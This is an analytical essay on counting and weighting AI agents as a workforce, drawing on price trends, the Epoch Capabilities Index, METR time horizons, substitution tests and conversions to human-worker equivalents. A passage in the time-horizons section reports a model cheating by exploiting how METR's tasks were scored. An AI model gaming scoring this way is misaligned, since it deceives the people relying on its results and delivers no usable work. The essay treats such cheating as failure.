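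Other improvements raise the number of instances directly. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, shrink the cache, or use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the model into parts and uses only some of them for each token. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of freely downloadable models, mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest way to reach moderate and high scores on a science test, while conventional models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so the design may not explain all of their cost advantage.

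The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can also move in opposite directions. A model that reasons at length may match a larger one after less training, but it writes many more tokens for each answer. Its developer would record a gain in effective compute but might still need more chips for the same number of tasks.

### The price of a fixed result

Prices measure running costs more directly. The constant-performance price is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a fixed score S:

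$$P_t(S) = \min_{m \,:\, s_m \ge S} \; \text{cost}_t(m)$$

The formula gives the price of the cheapest model m on sale at date t with a score of at least S. A later dollar's weight is the factor by which this price has fallen.

*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman with Luke Emberson (2026), estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of what it was, roughly a 13-fold decline. The data cover five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, Roodman and Emberson looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit.

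The average covers a wide range. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, put the yearly fall in cost at 7 to 10 times for game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 times for mathematics. Their leading example shows a faster fall. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop, compared with the 47-fold drop expected over 18 months at the average rate of 13 times a year.

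The decline in price also slows, from 75-fold a year when models first reach the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The decline can also be uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

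Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, which gave the cost of running the whole test. Prices came from archived web pages, and they treated a price change as a new data point. On GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models, but on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, only 21 prices for 19. They then fitted

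$$\log P_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{s_i}{1 - s_i} + \beta_2 t$$

where P is the cost of the test for model i at time t, s is the model's score, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score. A fall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to a β₂ of −1.6 to −2.3. The main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score. With all models included, the annual factor was smaller by almost half.

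They also found that prices fell much faster for hard levels than for easy ones, at 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhu's index, which estimates the price per token at equal capability across all the models on sale, fell much more slowly.

| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 13 times |
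| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, models with the best prices for their scores | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Listed price per token at equal capability | 1.7 times |

These rates differ enough to change almost any conclusion about the workforce. If a company doubles its spending in a year, its AI workforce in constant-performance dollars grows 3.3-fold at Zhu's rate, 10- to 20-fold at Gundlach and colleagues', and 26-fold at Roodman's.

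The gap arises partly because Zhu includes models that a buyer seeking the lowest price would ignore. This can't explain all of it, because when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, the price still fell only 1.6-fold a year. Above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold. Both thresholds are modest by 2026 standards, and the other studies also found slow declines for results that had become easy.

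Zhu's window also covers only 18 months, from January 2025 to July 2026, which is short for a trend, and starting or ending it a month later can noticeably change the rate. Two months in 2025 account for half of the fall, largely because of a few cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu's method gives a 7.0-fold annual fall, or 21.5-fold when models are weighted by token use. The second figure is higher than Roodman's average. It covers only one year and one marketplace, but it suggests that buyers moved towards models whose quality had improved most for the price.

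Older studies that priced tokens at a fixed score found larger falls. The price of matching GPT-3.5 dropped from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier study of six benchmarks found that prices fell 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the score, with the fastest falls in the most recent data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, starting from a later date, and using almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

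### Price per token and price per task

A buyer of agents pays for finished work, and a lower price per token doesn't guarantee that the work will cost less. Anthropic cut its charge for storing text in the cache by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the new model cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' main index, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers were more expensive.

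Cost also depends on how an operator organises the work. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, a task cost $8.46 on average with GPT-6 Astra, 154 times the 5.5 cents it cost with GLM, a Chinese model. Having one agent direct several others multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models, with no change in token prices. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that token use on coding tasks varies widely even between runs, and that runs with more tokens were not more successful.

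Zhu tried to measure the fall in the price per completed task but could not establish one. Three versions of the index gave a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, all with margins of error that included zero. The November 2026 revision of the paper withdraws the per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman and Emberson's data. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold fall they reported. Monthly token counts would settle much of the question, but someone would have to start collecting them now, because developers change their models and withdraw old ones.

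The estimates by Roodman and by Gundlach and colleagues include the number of tokens, which is a good reason to prefer them to a price per token. Estimates should also count failed attempts. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $2 on average, assuming that someone can recognise it. Even when failures are counted, the rate of decline can differ between sets of problems. Erol and colleagues, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

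Checking an AI's answer can cost more than producing it. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary argued that production work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so its price should fall much more slowly. For example, if a report takes $10 of AI and $20 of an employee's time to check, a 13-fold fall in the cost of AI lowers the total from $30 to $20.77, or by a factor of 1.4. A weight of 13 would describe the AI's contribution but overstate how many more usable reports the company gets for its money.

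### Profit margins and cheaper chips

A price can fall because the seller accepts less profit, with no change in what a model can do or how many copies fit on a chip. Another reader of the same summary, Nils Lehr, objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. If those losses grew, part of the fall in prices came from investors' subsidies.

Gundlach and colleagues partly separated the causes of falling prices by calculating the trend for open models alone. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024). Prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms for running models. If prices overall fell fivefold a year, for example, algorithms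 would account for a factor of 3, hardware for 1.3 and shrinking margins for the remaining 1.3.

This correction is useful but rough. Providers of open models can also sell at a loss to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues compare their factor of 3 a year with an experimental estimate of 3.1 for 2023 to 2025, which would be only about 1.8 a year if it covers two years of progress. Hardware prices also include margins. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a dollar bought 2.3 times as much computing performance when spent on GB300s as when spent on H100s or H200s, and 5.9 times as much when spent on Google's TPU v6e, presumably in part because Google does not pay Nvidia's margin.

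The weight should include margins and hardware if the aim is to measure what a budget buys. An analyst who has already converted chips into H100-equivalents should leave both out, since the count already includes the better hardware, and the figure of 3 is then the better starting point.

### From dollars to agents

A constant-performance price gives a weight per dollar. To get a weight per agent-hour, the analyst also needs to know what an hour of each agent costs:

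$$w = \frac{c_{\text{new}} / p_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}} / p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here c is the cost of an agent-hour and p is the cost of a finished task, so an agent finishes c / p tasks an hour. Suppose an old agent costs $1 an hour and $10 per task, so it finishes a tenth of a task an hour, and the cost of the task then falls 13-fold, to 77 cents.

| Cost of a new agent-hour | Tasks per agent-hour | Weight of a new agent | Agents the same budget runs | Total work |
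|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.077 | 0.1 | 1 | 13 times as many | 13 times |
| $1 | 1.3 | 13 | The same number | 13 times |
| $3 | 3.9 | 39 | A third as many | 13 times |

The budget buys 13 times as much work in every case. In the first row, all of the improvement is in the number of agents, so an analyst who also gave each agent a weight of 13 would count the improvement twice and report a 169-fold increase. Growth forecasts can contain the same double counting.

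### Work above the fixed level

None of these estimates puts a value on what only the newer model can do, which is often the reason for buying it. These newest abilities are becoming more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Progress in coding and competition mathematics depended less on higher spending, perhaps because developers had improved those skills through practice during training.

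One defence of the method is that today's frontier soon becomes a fixed level too. A statistician can start a price series for each new score as soon as a model reaches it, then link the series as in a chained price index. But the results then depend heavily on when each series starts, because prices fall much faster for new levels than for old ones. Some of the early fall may also come from developers training for popular tests. The Epoch AI report calls this practice "benchmark-maxxing", according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, though the practice cannot explain the whole decline.

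A safer approach is to apply the weight only to the spending it describes. Suppose a company spends $1 million on AI in each of two years. In the first year, it spends everything on routine questions. In the second, it spends $100,000 on routine questions and $900,000 on problems that no model could solve before. Multiplying the whole second budget by 13 gives $13 million at first-year prices, but multiplying only the routine part gives $1.3 million, which means the company got 30% more routine work done. The other $900,000 bought something that had no price in the first year, so its value can't be calculated from the fall in the cost of routine questions.

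## Weighting generations by benchmark results

Benchmarks directly test what each model can do, including work that older models could not do at any price. But the ratio between two models' scores depends mostly on how hard the test is, so it is not a capability weight. In scores that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. No later model can score above 100%, so its weight relative to GPT-4 on this test cannot exceed 1.09. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, GPT-4 got 1% and GPT-5 got 87%, a ratio of 87. That ratio is also imprecise, because a rounded 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the ratio between 58 and 174.

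Weighting AI models by a score requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Mass has such a scale, since 20 kilograms is twice 10 kilograms in any unit. The best-known single score for AI models does not, and in this respect it is like temperature in Celsius. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken the same tests, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once every new model does well on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fits one curve to all of them:

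$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores at once, so two models with no test in common can be compared through other models that share tests with both.

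A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

The expected score depends only on α(C − D), so it stays the same if we add 100 to every capability C and difficulty D, or if we double them all and halve every slope α. The zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167. That is 11% higher than GPT-5, but the percentage depends on the choice of anchors, and other anchors would fit the benchmark results equally well.

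| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra divided by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 150 | 167 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 50 | 67 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 20 | 37 | 1.85 |
| 130 | 230 | 315 | 1.37 |

Epoch AI has used two scales. The method paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a ratio of 1.66. On the published index, they score about 126 and 150, a ratio of 1.19.

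Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios, but they do not give a weight either. A 17-point gap multiplies the odds of success by e^(17α), which is 3.9 on WeirdML and 36 on ARC-AGI. But the expected score rises from 59% to 85% on WeirdML and from 72% to 99% on ARC-AGI, so the number of correct answers increases by a factor of about 1.4 on both. An analyst has to choose the tasks, and whether to compare odds or correct answers, before converting the gap into a number of agents.

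Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That claim depends on the benchmarks' curves all having the same S shape and differing only in position and steepness. A different shape might fit about as well, and it would change the spacing between models but hardly change their order.

The choice of tests can also affect the spacing. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as models trained to reason at length, so part of that acceleration may come from testing the new models on what they do best.

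Models also specialise in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Anthropic's models did better than the fitted curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the software index is the more sensible starting point for a fleet of coding agents.

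On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI announced a revision of the index that uses a Bayesian model. The revised method calculates a range of plausible values for each quantity, whereas the original found only the best-fitting value. The published score is the average of that range, with a 90% credible interval. The method allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. It also leaves out any AI model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

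The revision lets anyone who builds weights from the index carry the uncertainty in a score difference through to the final count, but it does not make ratios of scores meaningful. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the S-shaped curve, or the use of a single number to represent capability, is wrong.

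### From index points to training compute

One way to give a difference in capability a physical meaning is to ask how much more training would produce it. Ho and colleagues assume that, for a fixed training recipe, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

$$C = k \log F + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{F_2}{F_1} = e^{(C_2 - C_1)/k}$$

The coefficient k is the capability gained when training compute is multiplied by e. Its average estimate across three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four sizes in each, was 0.168. GPT-5 is 1.05 units of capability above GPT-4, so the gap corresponds to e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times as much training compute with unchanged algorithms.

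That figure is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a multiple of 190, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 6,300. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest family differed so much. The conversion also assumes that the same k applies to other companies' models and at every scale, although the benefit of many algorithmic improvements depends on scale.

Even a precise multiple would be a ratio of effective training compute, so it could not be used to weight a running instance.

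### Time horizons

METR's time horizon does have a true zero and a familiar unit, so its ratios mean something. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, where possible by timing people at work. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

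$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, a ratio of 61. (METR has since corrected recent models' horizons down by up to 20%. If GPT-5's fell by that much, the ratio would be 49.) Using 61 as a weight would mean that 61 instances of GPT-4 could do the work of one instance of GPT-5.

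METR measured horizons, which are lengths of task, so a model with a horizon 61 times as long does not necessarily finish 61 times as many tasks. Setting α to 1 for both models, purely as an illustration, allows a comparison of how often they would succeed.

| Task length for a person | GPT-4 succeeds | GPT-5 succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 78% | 99.5% | 1.3 |
| 15 minutes | 19% | 93% | 4.9 |
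| 1 hour | 5.5% | 78% | 14 |
| 214 minutes | 1.6% | 50% | 31 |
| 8 hours | 0.7% | 31% | 43 |

The last column can be used as a weight if both models take equally long per attempt and someone can recognise the successes. The weight approaches 61 only for tasks so long that both models nearly always fail. A steeper curve would raise this limit. At an α of 1.5, it would be 61^1.5, or about 480.

A manager might try to defend the weight of 61 by splitting a 214-minute task into 61 pieces of 3.5 minutes and giving one to each copy of GPT-4. Each piece succeeds half the time, so the chance that all of them succeed is 0.5^61, less than one in a quintillion. If each piece were checked and retried until it succeeded, the task would take only about 122 attempts on average, but someone would still have to divide it correctly and fit the results together, which may be the hardest part.

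The ratio also depends on the reliability required. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 719 minutes at 50% reliability, 2.5 times the 293 minutes of Opus 4.5. At 80% reliability, its horizon is only about 1.4 times as long. The 80% ratio is more relevant to a company whose agents work unsupervised, where failures do more damage.

Some models also get credit without doing the task, for example by exploiting how a test is scored. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. These estimates are 194, about 1,200 and more than 4,600 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. A measure of the workforce should count cheating as failure, because the employer receives no usable work and may not notice. METR also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current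 tasks, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even if the model had never cheated.

Analysts sometimes use the horizon to make the ECI easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the two on about 60% of the models that had both scores and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, reasonably close to METR's figures. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon.

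Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing index scores gives growth of about 9% a year from a base of 150, while converting points into time horizons gives a sevenfold increase. Both calculations use the same benchmark results, and neither measures how much more work an agent does. Close agreement between the index and METR's time horizons is no longer independent support, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists those time horizons among the inputs to the index.

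### How much of the older model replaces the newer one

A substitution test avoids these conversions. The tester picks a set of tasks and a success rate q, then gives the older model more resources until it reaches q:

$$w = \frac{R_{\text{old}}(q)}{R_{\text{new}}(q)}$$

R is whatever the count measures, such as agent-hours or chip-hours. If the older model needs 12 agent-hours per success and the newer model needs 3, the newer model has a weight of 4 on those tasks.

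The extra resources can go into longer reasoning. Epoch AI's scores include two of Anthropic's Sonnet models, released seven months apart in 2025, with different limits on how many tokens they could use to reason before answering.

| Model | Thinking limit (tokens) | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 22% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16,000 | 47% | 4% |
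| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32,000 | 53% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64,000 | 58% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32,000 | 78% | 10% |

*(A limit of "none" means that the model answered without a separate thinking stage.)*

On the competition problems, the older model with a limit of 16,000 thinking tokens beat the newer one with no thinking. But even with 64,000, it scored below the 78% that the newer model reached with 32,000. Each doubling of the older model's limit added five or six percentage points. If that continued, it would need about four more doublings, to about a million tokens, to match the newer model. That is about 30 times the newer model's limit, so on these problems a token from the newer model might be worth 30 from the older. The estimate is rough because the gains may run out and a model may use fewer tokens than its limit allows.

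Extra thinking did not improve the older model's score on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. The score stayed at 3% or 4% throughout. These scores rest on few correct answers, so the small differences could be chance, but they show no trend to extrapolate to 10%. The same pair of models therefore has a weight of perhaps 30 on one mathematics test and a weight that can't be measured on another.

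The older model can also make many attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of attempts needed to solve a task with probability q is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - q)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

An older model with a 10% success rate would need 15 attempts to match a newer one at 80%, and a model with a 1% success rate would need 160. But a model can also average 10% by solving half of the tasks 20% of the time and never solving the other half, in which case it cannot get past 50% however often it tries.

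Real tasks look more like the uneven case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software repairs, with automatic tests to identify a correct one. The share of problems it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. If every problem had been equally hard, 250 attempts with a 15.9% chance of success each would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved.

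Those results also depended on a reliable way to identify the correct repair. Brown and colleagues found that, without automatic tests, methods such as taking the most common answer stopped improving well before the chance that at least one attempt was correct stopped rising. If a person has to check the attempts instead, R should include the time that takes.

Substitution also ties the number of agents to how well they perform. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* argues that the first systems to match top experts may do so only by using a great deal of inference per task. Its example assumes $15 million of computing an hour, experts who cost $300 an hour, and AI that costs ten times as much as they do. That pays for 5,000 AI systems at any moment, equivalent in the essay to 20,000 experts because each system can work about four times as many hours as a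 person. Earlier estimates for such systems ran to tens or hundreds of millions. The inputs are guesses, and costs should fall quickly according to the essay, but the trade-off applies to any fleet, because raising every agent's thinking limit improves the agents but reduces how many the operator can run.

### When the older model never succeeds

If the older model never completes a task that the newer one can do, the newer model's weight is infinite. A single agent able to do one such task would then make the measured size of the workforce infinite. Price indexes have a similar problem with new products, which have no earlier price to compare against.

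A model that scores zero on a benchmark may still have a small true success rate. GPT-4o got 0% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, where GPT-5 got 25%. A model that fails all of 300 independent tasks could have a true success rate of up to 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If a newer model scores 25% on the same tasks, the test supports giving it a weight of at least 25 relative to the older model, and an analyst can publish that lower bound. Only more tests, or easier versions of the same tasks, could narrow the range of possible weights.

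Where even a bound is not useful, an analyst can set a threshold, such as 80% success on tasks that take a person an hour, then count each agent whose model exceeds it as one and ignore the rest. This count is easy to explain and involves no infinite weights, but a small change in a model's score can change it greatly. If the threshold is 50% and 30,000 agents switch from a model that scores 49% to one that scores 51%, the count rises from zero to 30,000, although the agents complete only 4% more tasks.

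Another option is to report each class of task separately. The newer model might have a weight of 1.3 on one-minute tasks and 14 on hour-long ones. Day-long tasks would start a new series with the newer model as the reference. This keeps real weights wherever they exist, but readers get several growth rates instead of one.

The simplest complete answer is a list of how many agents can do each level of work, where "can do" means succeeding at least 80% of the time. The company in this example is imaginary.

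| Agents that can do | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tasks | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| One-hour tasks | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| One-day tasks | 0 | 15,000 |

The rows above also include agents that can do day-long tasks, so the rows do not sum to the total number of agents. The company has a fifth fewer agents than before, but three times as many that can do hour-long tasks and, for the first time, some that can do day-long tasks. A single growth figure would leave out at least one of these changes.

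The vector is the best choice for published statistics because readers can pick the row that fits their question. A bar makes sense when the question requires a minimum capability, such as how many agents could carry out a day-long cyberattack. That count should exclude the 65,000 agents that could not.

### Saturated, leaked and faulty tests

All of these methods fail if the scores are wrong or carry too little information. Saturation is the most common problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model of the ECI to show how precision falls near the top of a test. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, plus or minus 4. If five ECI points still meant a doubling of the time horizon, a model scoring 50% would have a horizon 4.5 to 5.5 times as long as GPT-5's, and a model scoring 95% would have one 21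 to 64 times as long as GPT-5's.

Scores near the bottom of a test cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach. According to Epoch AI, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had errors, so it rescales the scores as if 57% were full marks. This raises GPT-5's score from 25% to 44%. If a later model got 50%, its corrected score would be 88%. Its odds of success would be 3 times GPT-5's on the raw scores and 9 times on the corrected ones, although its score would be twice GPT-5's in both cases. The correction assumes that models always fail faulty questions, but some models may guess the wrong answer that the benchmark counts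 as correct.

Guessing distorts scores at the low end of the scale. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. Epoch AI's adjustment for guessing lowers two models' raw scores of 40% and 70% to 20% and 60%, so the ratio between them rises from 1.75 to 3.

Contamination, in which a model has seen test questions during training, can inflate a weight without any obvious sign. Suppose an older model can answer 40% of a test's questions and a newer one can answer 50% without having seen any of them. If a fifth of the questions leaked before the newer model's training and it gets all of those right, its score rises to 60%. The ratio of scores goes from 1.25 to 1.5, and the odds ratio from 1.5 to 2.25, which doubles the capability gap implied by the ECI formula for this test. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open models train more aggressively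 for benchmarks, so weights based on benchmarks may be too high for the cheap models that could be run in the largest numbers.

A model's benchmark score may come from a different setting than the one its agents use. Epoch AI takes each model's best result on a benchmark across all settings, including the amount of thinking, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. In an earlier edition of the index that scored settings separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 138.1 without thinking and 142.5 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, a difference equivalent to most of a doubling in time horizon. If an operator limits thinking to fit more agents on each chip, and an analyst weights those agents by the best score, the total will overstate the workforce, because the chips could not run that many agents at the best-scoring setting.

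## Expressing AI capacity in human workers

Capability weights compare AI models with each other. To express the total in human workers, an analyst also needs to estimate how much AI output equals one person's working day. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

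### From OpenAI's chips to tokens

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips. It assumed that 44% of this, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users. That many H100s could perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day at their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI assumed that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak, and it settled on roughly 10²⁵ operations a day, or 12% of the 8-bit peak.

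The next input is the amount of computing GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, does per token. Epoch AI guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, that is 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 10^{11}} = 17 \text{ trillion} \qquad \frac{10^{25}}{10^{11}} = 100 \text{ trillion tokens a day}$$

Epoch AI rounded this to between 10 and 100 trillion.

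Epoch AI also estimated the daily token total from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI projected 4 billion a day by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for software developers who pay to use the model directly, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. A statistical mixture of the two approaches has a median of 19 trillion.

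The agreement between 20 trillion and the range from hardware is mildly reassuring, but the message length is a guess, and halving it would halve the usage estimate. Epoch AI also compared its total with Google's, which it put at about 35 trillion tokens a day. Google's figure is for tokens processed, so it may include input as well as output.

The usage method also conflates capacity with work done. It counts tokens that GPT-5 was already using to serve ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI could not have moved all 7 million digital workers to other jobs without cutting off those users.

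### Three exchange rates

The number of workers that 19 trillion tokens represent depends on how many tokens are equivalent to a day of one person's work. Epoch AI based its estimate on human thinking speed and on GPT-5's token use in tests by METR. It compared the result with that of an older method based on the computing power of the brain.

| Exchange rate | One worker's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
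| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Operations in a human brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 100,000 |

The thinking-speed rate assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 182,400 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Epoch AI based the rate on thinking rather than speech or writing because people think far more than they say or write. The weak point is the assumption that one token from GPT-5 does as much as one token of human thought.

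The METR rate replaces that assumption with a measurement. On software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute processes 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 used 3 to 33 tokens for each token of human thought.

Software may be a poor guide to other work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate with far fewer tokens than a person would need. Suppose a translator takes an hour to translate 500 words and GPT-5 writes only the translation, about 670 tokens. GPT-5 would then need about 5,300 tokens to do a translator's daily work, and the same 19 trillion tokens would equal 3.6 billion translators, far more than the demand for translation could occupy.

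Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and METR rates to reach its median of 7 million workers, which implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. This median is close to the midpoint of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, which is 7.6 million workers. Weighting the two rates equally on that scale would give about 25 million, so the published median appears to give the METR rate much more weight. I would be wary of using the median for work other than software.

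The brain method divides 10²⁵ operations a day by the 86,400 seconds in a day, and then by 10¹⁵, a common guess at how many operations a brain performs each second. This gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

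Part of the remaining gap comes from mismatched hours. The brain figure is for brains running 24 hours a day, while the token rates are for people working eight. Converting the brains to eight-hour workers triples their number to about 350,000, which is a twentieth of 7 million. The 10¹⁵ figure is also very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

These rates give far too many workers when applied to a token total that includes cached input. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites a call-center consultancy where 96% of the AI agents' input was old conversation being reread. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, a trillion daily tokens of such input would convert to 4.2 million workers, but new input would account for only about 170,000 of them.

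### Counting hours

In 2026, Epoch AI converted agents into people more simply, by comparing working time. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees (168 / 40). This converts its figure of 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models into about 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents, and the 1.9 billion agents that could run on DeepSeek V4 Pro into 8 billion. For scale, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

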